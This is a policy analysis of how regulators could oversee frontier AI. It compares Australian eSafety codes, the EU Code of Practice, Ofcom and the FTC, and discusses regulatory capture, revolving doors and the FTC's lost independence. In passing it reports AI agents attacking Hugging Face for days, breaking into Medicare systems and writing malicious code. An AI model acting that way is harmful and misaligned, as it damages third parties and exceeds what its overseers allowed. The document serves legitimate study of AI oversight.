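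Dangerous information needs stronger protection than a commercial secret. If a regulator copied a frontier model's weights to its own computers, thieves could steal them from a second place, possibly one with weaker defences. Evaluators should usually work on the developer's systems, which the Commission's rules allow. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect any access it received, its spokesperson gave no specifics, The Decoder reported. The July rules require the Commission to assess outside experts' security before appointing them, but set no particular standard, such as the clearance AISI requires for its biological work.

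Some of the rules also fit ordinary business documents better than evidence from a cyberattack. When the Commission considers withholding a file from a company in exceptional circumstances, it weighs the harm to whoever supplied the file. But disclosing a description of an unpatched flaw could harm other people far more than the supplier. The AI Act's general confidentiality rules protect public security, however, so the Commission would have another reason to withhold the description.

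Under its rules on sending files, the Commission treats a digital document that contains malware as not received and gives the sender a chance to fix the problem. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the malicious code that an agent wrote could be among the most important evidence, so the AI Office would need a secure way to accept it.

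## Industry codes: cooperation and the risk of capture

A regulator can use an information notice to find out what a company did, but someone also has to set the standards for judging it. Companies usually know more than regulators about what their products can do and which safeguards are practical. Australia and the EU have therefore let companies help write the rules, which also gives them a chance to shape the rules to suit themselves.

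### How Australia makes a code

The Online Safety Act 2021 requires eSafety to ask industry for a draft code before writing rules itself. eSafety sends trade associations a notice with a list of subjects and a deadline. The associations write a draft, consult the public and submit the result. The commissioner can register the draft only if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". Registration makes the code enforceable. If she refuses to register it, she can write a binding standard instead.

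A code is slightly gentler on companies than a standard. eSafety can seek a court penalty as soon as a company breaches a standard. If a company breaches a code, eSafety can direct it to comply and can seek a penalty only if it disobeys that direction, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025). According to eSafety, Parliament can also veto a standard but not a code.

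The first round of codes dealt with the worst illegal material. eSafety sent its notices in April 2022 and later extended the deadline from September to November. On 31 May 2023 the commissioner rejected two of the eight drafts. One covered messaging, dating and gaming services, and the other "designated internet services", a broad category that includes most websites and apps, including AI generators. She also gave search companies more time to address generative AI in their code, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner rejects registration of two online safety codes*.

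eSafety then wrote standards for the two sectors whose drafts it had refused. They took effect on 22 December 2024, 32 months after the first notices, as eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* records. The standard for designated internet services covers image generators without adequate controls and sites that distribute AI models, and it is probably the one behind eSafety's investigation of xAI.

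### The codes for AI chatbots

The second round produced the codes that have applied to chatbots and AI companions since March 2026. On 1 July 2024 eSafety asked five trade associations for codes to keep children away from pornography, extreme violence and material about self-harm. The associations represent mobile networks, other telecoms companies, electronics suppliers, games companies and internet platforms, and none specialises in AI. Members of the platforms' association, Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), include Google, Meta and Microsoft.

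Most of the drafts arrived in February 2025, ten weeks after the original deadline, because industry had asked for extensions. In April the commissioner told the associations that none of the drafts gave enough protection. She registered three revised codes in June but asked for changes to the rest. One of her main complaints was that the rules on companion chatbots did not cover those built into social media or messaging services, according to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*. The associations sent new drafts on 4 July, and she registered six more codes on 9 September.

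The finished code for messaging, dating and gaming services, eSafety's *Schedule 5* (2025), includes separate duties for companion chatbots. eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025) has similar duties for standalone AI services. Under both, the company must assess the risk that its chatbot will generate five kinds of material: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, extreme violence and instructions for violence. It rates each risk separately as high, moderate or low.

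A companion app with a high risk of generating pornography and a moderate risk of generating self-harm material must check users' ages before letting them generate pornography. For self-harm material, it can either check ages, or it can keep the chatbot from producing the material, test the model regularly and fix any problems it finds. The company must also employ, or have access to, enough qualified safety staff.

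A company can avoid these duties if its controls make the risk "immaterial". eSafety interprets that exception narrowly in its guidance. It says a risk is immaterial only if it is very unlikely to occur, because the consequences of generating such material are almost always significant. It also says that even general-purpose services that forbid the material usually carry some risk. A general-purpose assistant may therefore fall under the code unless its safeguards are very good.

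The duty to test models is a small piece of frontier oversight, but it covers only the five kinds of material. Companies must tell eSafety about significant changes that affect the risk to children, but do not have to disclose confidential information. The codes recommend but do not require that companies report harmful changes before announcing them publicly.

The code places the fewest demands on developers that supply pre-trained models to other businesses for use in those businesses' own services. It automatically treats this supply as low risk and requires no risk assessment. This exemption makes some sense for child safety, because the business customer controls who uses the final product. It would be a serious gap in frontier oversight, because the developer trains the model and knows the most about it.

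### Codes in the EU and Britain

The EU used a different method for its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the text and chair four working groups, in which almost 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, commented on drafts. The process began on 30 September 2024. The experts published three drafts before the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline.

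The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign it promise to write a safety framework, evaluate their models for dangerous abilities, arrange independent outside evaluations (with some exceptions) and report serious incidents. They must first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it.

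More than two dozen companies signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while a company that has not signed, such as Meta, has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. If the experts had failed to produce an adequate code, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself.

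Ofcom writes its own codes after consulting companies and the public. It submits them to the Secretary of State, who presents them to Parliament, as with the first *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025). A company that adopts the measures in a code counts as complying with the duties they cover, though it may choose other measures if it can justify them.

| | Australian code | Australian standard | EU Code of Practice | Ofcom code |
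|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Trade associations | eSafety | Independent experts | Ofcom |
| Who approves it | eSafety | eSafety, subject to Parliament's veto | Commission and AI Board | Secretary of State and Parliament |
| Must companies follow it? | Yes, but eSafety must issue a direction before seeking a penalty | Yes | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance | No, but following it counts as compliance |

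Companies can still influence a regulator's code, because they answer its consultations and can warn that a measure would cost too much. A detailed code can also lead companies to do no more than it requires. A speaker in a February 2025 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025), complained that "if it is not in the code, services probably will not do it." Frontier developers might likewise run only the tests on an official list, even after a new model made it outdated.

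### When cooperation turns into capture

The best-known defence of cooperative regulation is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argue that a regulator should start with persuasion and move up a pyramid of sanctions only if a company resists. The sanctions rise from warning letters through civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of the company's licence to its permanent loss. Most companies will cooperate near the bottom if they believe the regulator can and will go higher.

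Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and the company faces punishment for breaking them. Australia's codes are close to this, except that trade associations write them for whole sectors. eSafety wrote rules itself in the first round, which made its threat to do so again believable. That may be why the associations gave way on companion chatbots in 2025 and eSafety did not need to write any standards in the second round.

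An overseer of frontier AI would need a similar threat. The AI Office can fine a developer or restrict a model's sale, but it has no express power to stop a training run. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, a developer would have less reason to accept friendly advice about a training run than about a product launch.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that repeated contact builds trust but also makes capture easier. As a remedy, they proposed giving public-interest groups access to all the information the regulator sees, a seat in negotiations, and the right to sue a company if the regulator did not.

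Neither Australia nor the EU went that far. In Australia, the trade associations ran the public consultation on their own drafts, so child-safety groups had to send comments to the industry they wanted to restrain. In the EU, campaign groups joined the working groups, but developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained about these workshops in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025).

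In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they lobby hard for it, while the cost to each member of the public is usually too small to be worth fighting over.

In Stigler's view, an industry could benefit from a strict rule if it kept out competitors. A large AI developer could afford expensive compulsory tests more easily than a start-up could. Critics can therefore cite either weak or strict AI rules as evidence of capture, which makes the accusation easy to make and hard to disprove.

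Daniel Carpenter and David Moss tried to fix this problem in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection they edited. They define capture as regulation that industry, through its own intent and action, has consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter's chapter says that someone who alleges capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that others can challenge;
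2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry sought this change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation.

### Testing the Australian and EU records

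Australian law's requirement for appropriate community safeguards is a reasonable starting point for defining the public interest there. The known changes to the codes mostly moved them towards that standard, so they are poor evidence of capture. The commissioner refused two drafts in 2023, rejected every first draft in 2025, and got the associations to extend the companion-chatbot rules to social media and messaging services.

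Industry did gain time, since eSafety extended the deadline by about ten weeks in each round. The associations asked for the later extensions, so there is evidence of both intent and action. But eSafety says it agreed so that the associations could consider new regulatory developments, including Australia's minimum age for social media. Some delay would have been sensible for that reason even if industry had no influence.

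The automatic low-risk rating for developers that supply models to businesses deserves more suspicion. To show that it resulted from capture, a researcher would need evidence that eSafety originally wanted these developers to assess their risks and that the associations persuaded it to give way. The public history of the drafts records no such dispute. Even if there was one, the rating would probably be a case of weak capture, because children still have more protection than they would without a code.

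Australia is now abandoning industry drafting of codes. An independent review recommended that the commissioner write compulsory codes, with scrutiny by Parliament, according to Digital Rights Watch's *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026). The Digital Duty of Care law passed in November instead replaces the codes with a duty written by Parliament, and eSafety's guidance will be central to deciding which protections are sufficient, according to Diario Popular's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a las plataformas digitales* (2026). The law also lets people sue companies for harm, including in class actions, which is a step towards what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

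DIGI, which helped write the codes, says the new law is too vague for businesses to know how to comply (Daily Maverick, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). The complaint may be fair, but DIGI is also losing the power to write the details.

The EU's Code of Practice is a clearer example of rules becoming weaker. The second draft, from December 2024, required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, moved this risk to an optional list, while the compulsory list still included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google and Meta had publicly attacked the code in February, which is evidence that industry wanted weaker rules and pressed for them.

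Whether this moved the code away from the public interest depends on what the code is for. Someone who mainly wants protection for fundamental rights would regard the change as a loss, while someone worried about escaped AI agents might prefer a shorter list that includes cyberattacks and loss of control. The companies' influence is also hard to isolate, because the US government opposed the code too, and the experts may have decided that discrimination fitted poorly with the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The companies' comments and notes from their workshops would help show how much they influenced the change.

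Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence against capture. A code written for the industry's benefit should have been easy to accept, but other large developers did sign, and what suited them may not have suited Meta, which released many of its models for anyone to download.

The risk would be greater if eSafety or Ofcom had to approve a code for frontier models. The commissioner could see that the 2025 drafts left out companion chatbots on social media, because anyone could open an app and find one. A weak testing rule would be much harder to spot. If developers proposed a token limit for cyber tests that was too low to reveal what a model could do, a regulator without experienced evaluators might well approve it even without being lobbied, because it would know less than the companies.

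### Whether the relationships carry over

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI develop AI models, and each also runs or shares an owner with services that content-harm regulators have dealt with for years. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less history with these regulators. If good relationships carried over, the companies with platforms might cooperate more readily on frontier AI. The EU code offers a rough check of whether they do.

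| Company | Main link with content-harm regulators | EU Code of Practice, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | YouTube and Search | Signed in full |
| Microsoft | Bing and LinkedIn | Signed in full |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram | Declined |
| xAI | X | Signed the safety chapter only |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | Little | Signed in full |

Both developers without a major social platform signed in full, but only two of the four that have one did. Six companies are far too few for a firm conclusion, and signing a code is only one form of cooperation. Still, the pattern doesn't suggest that years of dealing with online-harm regulators make a company more cooperative about frontier models. A company's lawyers may even learn from long experience how to resist. X, for example, has fought eSafety in court for years.

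Work on a code, like the FTC's letters about image removal, mostly puts a regulator in touch with lawyers, policy staff and trust and safety teams. In the Hugging Face case, the people who mattered were the researchers who set up the test and the security staff who received the alerts. A policy manager could help a regulator find them, but might not know that anything had gone wrong.

OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in, for example, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Any useful contacts its policy staff had in the Australian government did not get the warning to the right people any faster. An overseer of frontier models would do better to require each developer to name a senior researcher and a security manager it could call at any hour.

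The case for carrying over the regulators' negotiating experience is stronger. eSafety's staff have learned to set deadlines, reject an inadequate draft and explain what has to change. An overseer of frontier AI could use those skills if it also had evaluators to tell the negotiators which changes mattered.

### Job moves between regulators and companies

Capture can also happen through jobs. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, and one who came from the company may share its outlook. But former employees also know where to look for problems. Evidence from other fields supports both views.

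Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 civil cases. Lawyers who later left for law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show employers their skills. The study found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. But in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them.

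The difference may come from how easily outsiders can judge the work. A tough court case is public and makes a lawyer look good, while a generous decision on a technical patent is hard for anyone but the applicant to notice. Frontier AI evaluation is closer to patent examination, because few people could tell that an evaluator had chosen a slightly easier test.

In *The FTC's Big Tech Revolving Door Problem* (2019), the campaign group Public Citizen looked at 41 senior FTC officials from the previous two decades. It found that 31 had moved between the agency and work for companies with an interest in FTC matters, and that 26 of the 41 (63%) had such links to the technology sector. Public Citizen did not measure whether these officials treated technology companies more leniently.

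Comparable counts for Ofcom, eSafety or the AI Office are hard to find, but there are prominent individual cases. Gill Whitehead, who took over Ofcom's online-safety work in 2023, had worked for Google earlier in her career but came to the job from running the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Having worked in the industry does not necessarily make a regulator lenient towards it. Julie Inman Grant worked for Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe before becoming eSafety Commissioner, and then spent years pursuing Twitter, now X, through the courts.

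Frontier evaluators may face a stronger pull towards industry than content-harm staff do. They have the same skills as developers' researchers and often belong to the same professional circles, and developers can pay them much more. In Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak calls one result of such closeness "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people or respect them. METR has admitted that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, which suggests that a relationship can affect an evaluator's judgement even when nobody is changing jobs.

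A long ban on joining AI developers would reduce evaluators' temptation to favour a possible future employer, but it would also put off many of the people an overseer most needs. A rule that evaluators must declare job talks with a developer, and come off that developer's cases while the talks continue, would deter fewer of them. A second evaluator could also repeat a sample of important tests, which would catch honest mistakes as well as favours.

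## The FTC's independence after the 2025 commissioner removals

An overseer has to resist pressure from the president as well as from industry. A president may want a friendly developer left alone or a critic investigated. For most of its history, the FTC had some legal protection against this pressure. It lost that protection for good in June 2026, the same summer it began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

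### The design of 1914

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The law let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", as the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains. A new president could usually build a majority fairly soon, but members of the other party kept their seats and could read the files, vote against a case and publish their reasons.

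President Franklin Roosevelt fired FTC commissioner William Humphrey over policy disagreements in 1933. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court sided with the estate. It reasoned that the FTC mostly filled in the details of Congress's laws and judged cases, so it did not exercise the executive power that belongs to the president. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection from removal.

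### The removals and the lawsuit

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them only that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and accused neither of neglect or misconduct. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously.

Slaughter and Bedoya both sued over their removals. Bedoya then resigned, so the district court dismissed his claims as moot, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The court ruled that Slaughter could return to work. In early September 2025, an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. Later that month, the Supreme Court let Trump keep her off the commission while it considered the case, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

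On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limits on removing FTC commissioners violate the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses that power for him, because otherwise voters could not hold him responsible for what those officials do. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. The ruling also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

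Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent argues that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had accepted independent commissions since 1887. Congress gave these agencies great power on the understanding that they would keep some distance from the president, and she warned that without it a president could use them to punish opponents and reward friends. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with Roberts, also saw a danger in the president's control of agencies that Congress had empowered to make law and judge cases as well as enforce the law. He wants Congress and the courts to take back the lawmaking and judging powers.

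### Two commissioners, three vacancies

The FTC now has only two commissioners, Chairman Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. On 9 November Trump nominated Mufarrige, who wrote to the nudify sites, for Bedoya's old seat, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026). *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the administration was hurrying to get its nominees confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January. If the Senate confirms Mufarrige, the FTC will have three Republicans and two empty seats.

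The party-balance rule survived the ruling, but it only limits how many seats one party can hold and doesn't require a president to nominate anyone from the other party. TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner* reports that Senator Ted Cruz made the same point about the Federal Communications Commission in November, when Democrats objected to a third Republican there. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) concludes that the ruling effectively ends the requirement for a bipartisan FTC. That seems right in practice, since a president can now fire the minority members and leave their seats empty.

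### White House direction of AI policy

Trump had started directing the FTC's work well before the Supreme Court said he could. In February 2025 he signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. It requires independent agencies to send major draft rules to the White House for review. Their heads must also consult White House officials about priorities, and their staff must follow the president's and attorney general's reading of the law. The review would not normally cover an investigation of one company, because an investigation isn't a rule. The duty to consult on priorities is more important for AI, because it gives the White House regular chances to say which companies or problems should come first.

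In July 2025 the White House gave the FTC more specific instructions in *America's AI Action Plan*. The FTC was to check that investigations begun under President Biden did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and to review its past orders and try to change or cancel any that did.

The best-known result was the case of Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that users could type a few words and get a detailed review full of invented facts, and a settlement barred the company from offering such a service. In December 2025 the FTC reopened and set aside the order, citing the Action Plan.

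It is hard to know how much the plan influenced the decision to cancel the Rytr order. The original vote was three to two, and Ferguson was one of the two Republicans who dissented. He objected at the time to punishing a company for a tool that its customers might misuse, so he may well have wanted to cancel the order anyway. His dissent also shows why minority commissioners were useful, since it gave the public in 2024 a detailed argument against the case by someone who had seen the evidence. When the FTC cancelled the order a year later, it had no Democratic commissioner to write an opposing argument.

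The reasoning behind the reversal would suit a frontier overseer poorly. Mufarrige said in December that the FTC should not condemn a technology merely because someone could use it harmfully. That rule is defensible for writing software, which has many honest uses, but frontier oversight is largely about what a model could do. An overseer that waited for customers to misuse a model would have little reason to test it before release. Ferguson's later suggestion that developers should be liable when their agents hack someone fits the rule better than it first appears, because the agents in those cases had already done the harm.

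Another executive order, in December 2025, gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models, and when it overrides state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs". The theory is that a developer forced to make its model less accurate would be deceiving its customers. The order cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as one that might require false results. The deadline was 11 March 2026. It isn't clear that the FTC met it, and in any case a policy statement only gives the agency's opinion, which a judge could reject.

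This instruction differs from the one about old orders because a successful policy statement would help developers resist state rules, whereas cancelling the Rytr order loosened the FTC's own control over one company. An agency can hardly oversee AI developers neutrally if the president can also assign it to argue their side against other regulators.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

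The White House placed oversight of frontier AI largely outside the FTC. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but no one can enforce it in court.

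If a company told customers that it followed the accord and then ignored its own auditor, the FTC could still bring an ordinary deception case. That decision would depend on the FTC's chairman, whom the accord's sponsor can fire.

Five days after the signing, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office and a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These October reports describe Ferguson as a member under Clayton, not a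 co-chair, so either his role has since grown or people are using the titles loosely.

The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. Its main task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, which would make the deadline around 1 February 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right, but that priority is worrying in someone who might have to tell an American developer to stop.

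The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate the department's AI cases, recommend priorities and act as the main contact with Clayton's force. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or settle a case. This could affect the FTC, which generally has to offer civil penalty cases to the Justice Department first, including those under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A penalty case against an AI company would therefore probably come before the task force.

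### What independence is worth

Supporters of presidential control have a better argument for frontier AI than for most of the FTC's work. Stopping a leading developer's training run could affect defence, the stock market and relations with China, and it would be odd to leave that decision to five unelected commissioners. If the president made the decision and it went badly, voters would at least know whom to hold responsible. Meador made the general point in September, saying that Americans have a constitutional right to control the FTC through the president, according to Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026).

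The FTC's conduct since the removals gives this side some support, because a president who wanted the agency to protect the technology industry above all else would have stopped at least some of its actions. In September 2025, the FTC demanded information about companion chatbots from Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and ended a case it had inherited against Amazon with a $2.5 billion judgment. It has also sued Uber and Live Nation, and it is now investigating leading AI developers over incidents that would concern a frontier AI overseer.

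The strongest evidence for selective enforcement is the FTC's demand in May 2025 for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. Elon Musk, who owned X, was working for Trump at the time. A federal judge blocked the demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Her ruling was preliminary, but it is troubling for frontier oversight, which relies on outsiders such as METR to find things that developers would rather not publish. The FTC's current inquiry also covers METR, perhaps only as a source of evidence, but after the Media Matters case other evaluators could reasonably worry.

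There is less evidence of deals with favoured developers, partly because such favours leave little trace. Suppose the FTC had good evidence against two developers and pursued only the one that had annoyed the president. That company could defend itself before a judge, and would get a more neutral hearing than in the past, since Ferguson wants to bring cases in federal court instead of before the FTC's own judges. But the other company would have no reason to complain, and no court would review the decision to leave it alone. A Democratic commissioner who had seen both files could have objected publicly.

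Overseers of frontier AI most need independence when choosing whom to investigate and reporting what a test found. Politicians have a stronger claim to decide how much risk to accept, once they have an honest account of it. The British select committee's plan divides the work between AISI and ministers roughly this way. An American version would need evaluators who could publish an unwelcome result about a national champion without losing their jobs.

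### What Congress can still protect

Congress can no longer give protection from removal without cause to commissioners who enforce the law against companies. It could still make it harder for one party to act alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress could require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present, or more than a simple majority vote. On a full commission with three Republicans and two Democrats, if action required four votes, at least one Democrat would have to agree.

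Such a rule would be dangerous for emergency orders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about three days, and a commission could easily spend that long looking for a fourth vote. The rule would work better for decisions to close an investigation, where delay does less harm and a quiet favour is more likely.

An evaluation body might keep more independence than a regulator. Roberts noted that the Court has distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress do its work. An American institute that tested models with developers' consent and reported to Congress might therefore have leaders whom the president could not fire at will. The argument for protecting them would be much weaker if Congress let the institute compel access or halt a training run. Even without those powers, their protection would be uncertain, since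 Sotomayor thinks the ruling threatens the board that investigates chemical disasters.

On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI regulator would have no such tradition. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may raise questions about job protection for ordinary civil servants. Weakening that protection would affect an AI regulator's evaluators as well as its leaders.

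### Independence at the other agencies

| Agency | Who appoints its leaders | When they can be removed early | Main form of political direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | President, with Senate consent | At any time, for any reason | White House review of major rules and consultation on priorities |
| Ofcom | Ministers appoint the chair and approve the choice of chief executive | The chair, for listed reasons such as misbehaviour | Strategic priorities, and changes to draft safety codes in exceptional cases |
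| eSafety | Minister | For listed reasons such as misbehaviour or incapacity | General written directions |
| AI Office | European Commission | The Commission can move its head like other senior officials | Commissioners take the final decisions |

Ofcom has the best formal protection of the four. It also gets much of its money from industry fees, so ministers have less opportunity to punish it through the budget. But the Online Safety Act lets a minister order changes to a draft code for exceptional reasons, including relations with a foreign government. If the US government objected to a draft code that affected American AI companies, a minister could lawfully give in by ordering changes to it.

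eSafety depends heavily on one person. A commissioner with a fixed term can be stubborn, as Inman Grant has been with X, but has no colleagues with an equal vote who could publish a dissent. A government that wanted a gentler regulator could wait for the term to end and appoint someone else.

British and Australian courts would not strike down these protections for the reasons Roberts gave, because neither country gives all executive power to an elected president. Their parliaments could still repeal the protections with an ordinary law, which a government with a secure majority could pass in a few months.

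## Free-speech objections to online-safety regulators

Many critics regard Ofcom, eSafety and the European Commission as censors, and making these agencies more independent of politicians would not reassure those critics. If one of the agencies took on oversight of frontier AI, an American developer could also accuse it of censorship when it wanted to resist a question about hacking tests.

### Over-removal, vague standards and foreign rules

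Critics say takedown duties make companies delete too much. A platform risks a fine if it leaves up an illegal picture but usually risks only annoying a user if it deletes a lawful one, so deletion is the safer choice when staff are unsure and have a deadline.

This criticism fits the TAKE IT DOWN Act well. Before the Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that its removal section covers more kinds of sexual image than its criminal section, gives platforms too little time to check requests and does too little to deter false ones. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the criminal offence but opposed the removal section as open to misuse. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody got treated worse online. He may have been joking, but he can now fire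 the commissioners who enforce the Act.

The evidence of over-removal is mixed. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield sampled copyright takedown requests from a set of more than 108 million. About 28% were of doubtful validity, and another 4% or so targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work. Automated systems sent most of the requests, so victims of image abuse may make fewer mistakes.

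A German law gave platforms 24 hours to delete obviously illegal posts, and critics predicted mass deletion. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed about 21% of the items that users reported under the law, and Twitter about 11%. Those rates suggest that the platforms didn't delete indiscriminately, but they don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful. In 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, studied deleted comments in Germany, France and Sweden and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% were lawful, depending on the sample. But platforms' own rules also ban lawful material such as spam, so the law may not have caused the deletions.

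Ofcom usually replies that it regulates systems and does not order companies to remove individual posts. The British Act also tells platforms to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression when they choose safety measures, and the DSA makes them explain removals and hear complaints. That is a good answer for Ofcom and the Commission, but it works less well for eSafety, which can order the removal of a single post, and for the FTC, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act is about individual images.

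Critics also object that a vague standard of harm gives officials power over lawful speech. British ministers partly conceded this in 2022, when they dropped planned duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults. Child abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so rules against it leave officials less discretion. Abuse between adults is harder to define. In 2024 eSafety ordered X to remove a post in which Chris Elston, a Canadian campaigner, had insulted an Australian transgender man. After an appeal that took more than a year, a tribunal overturned the order in July 2025 because it was not satisfied that Elston had intended to cause serious harm.

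The third objection, that foreign regulators impose their rules on Americans, is strongest when a regulator asks for worldwide removal. eSafety did so in April 2024 over a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X had blocked the video in Australia but refused to remove it worldwide. A judge declined to extend a temporary order against X, partly out of respect for other countries' right to make their own rules, and eSafety dropped the case. Ofcom says it protects people in the UK, and a company can often satisfy it by blocking British users. But companies that prefer one set of rules for everyone may still apply a European standard to American users.

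### The court cases

Courts have decided surprisingly little about free speech in these disputes.

| Dispute | Latest outcome | Ruling on free speech |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety and X: stabbing video | eSafety dropped the case, June 2024 | None |
| eSafety and X: transparency notice | X admitted a breach, May 2026 | None |
| Researchers and the US State Department: visa policy | Judge suspended the policy, July 2026 | Preliminary, for the researchers |
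| eSafety and X: messaging standard | X won, August 2026 | None |
| 4chan and Ofcom | Judge dismissed 4chan's suit, September 2026 | None |
| xAI and Minnesota: nudification ban | Appeals court put the law on hold, October 2026 | None so far |

4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. About 7% of 4chan's visitors are British, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026). The forums argued that Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment and that Ofcom should have sent them through a legal-assistance treaty instead of by email. They also said the fees Ofcom charges platforms made its work commercial, so it had lost its immunity as a foreign government body.

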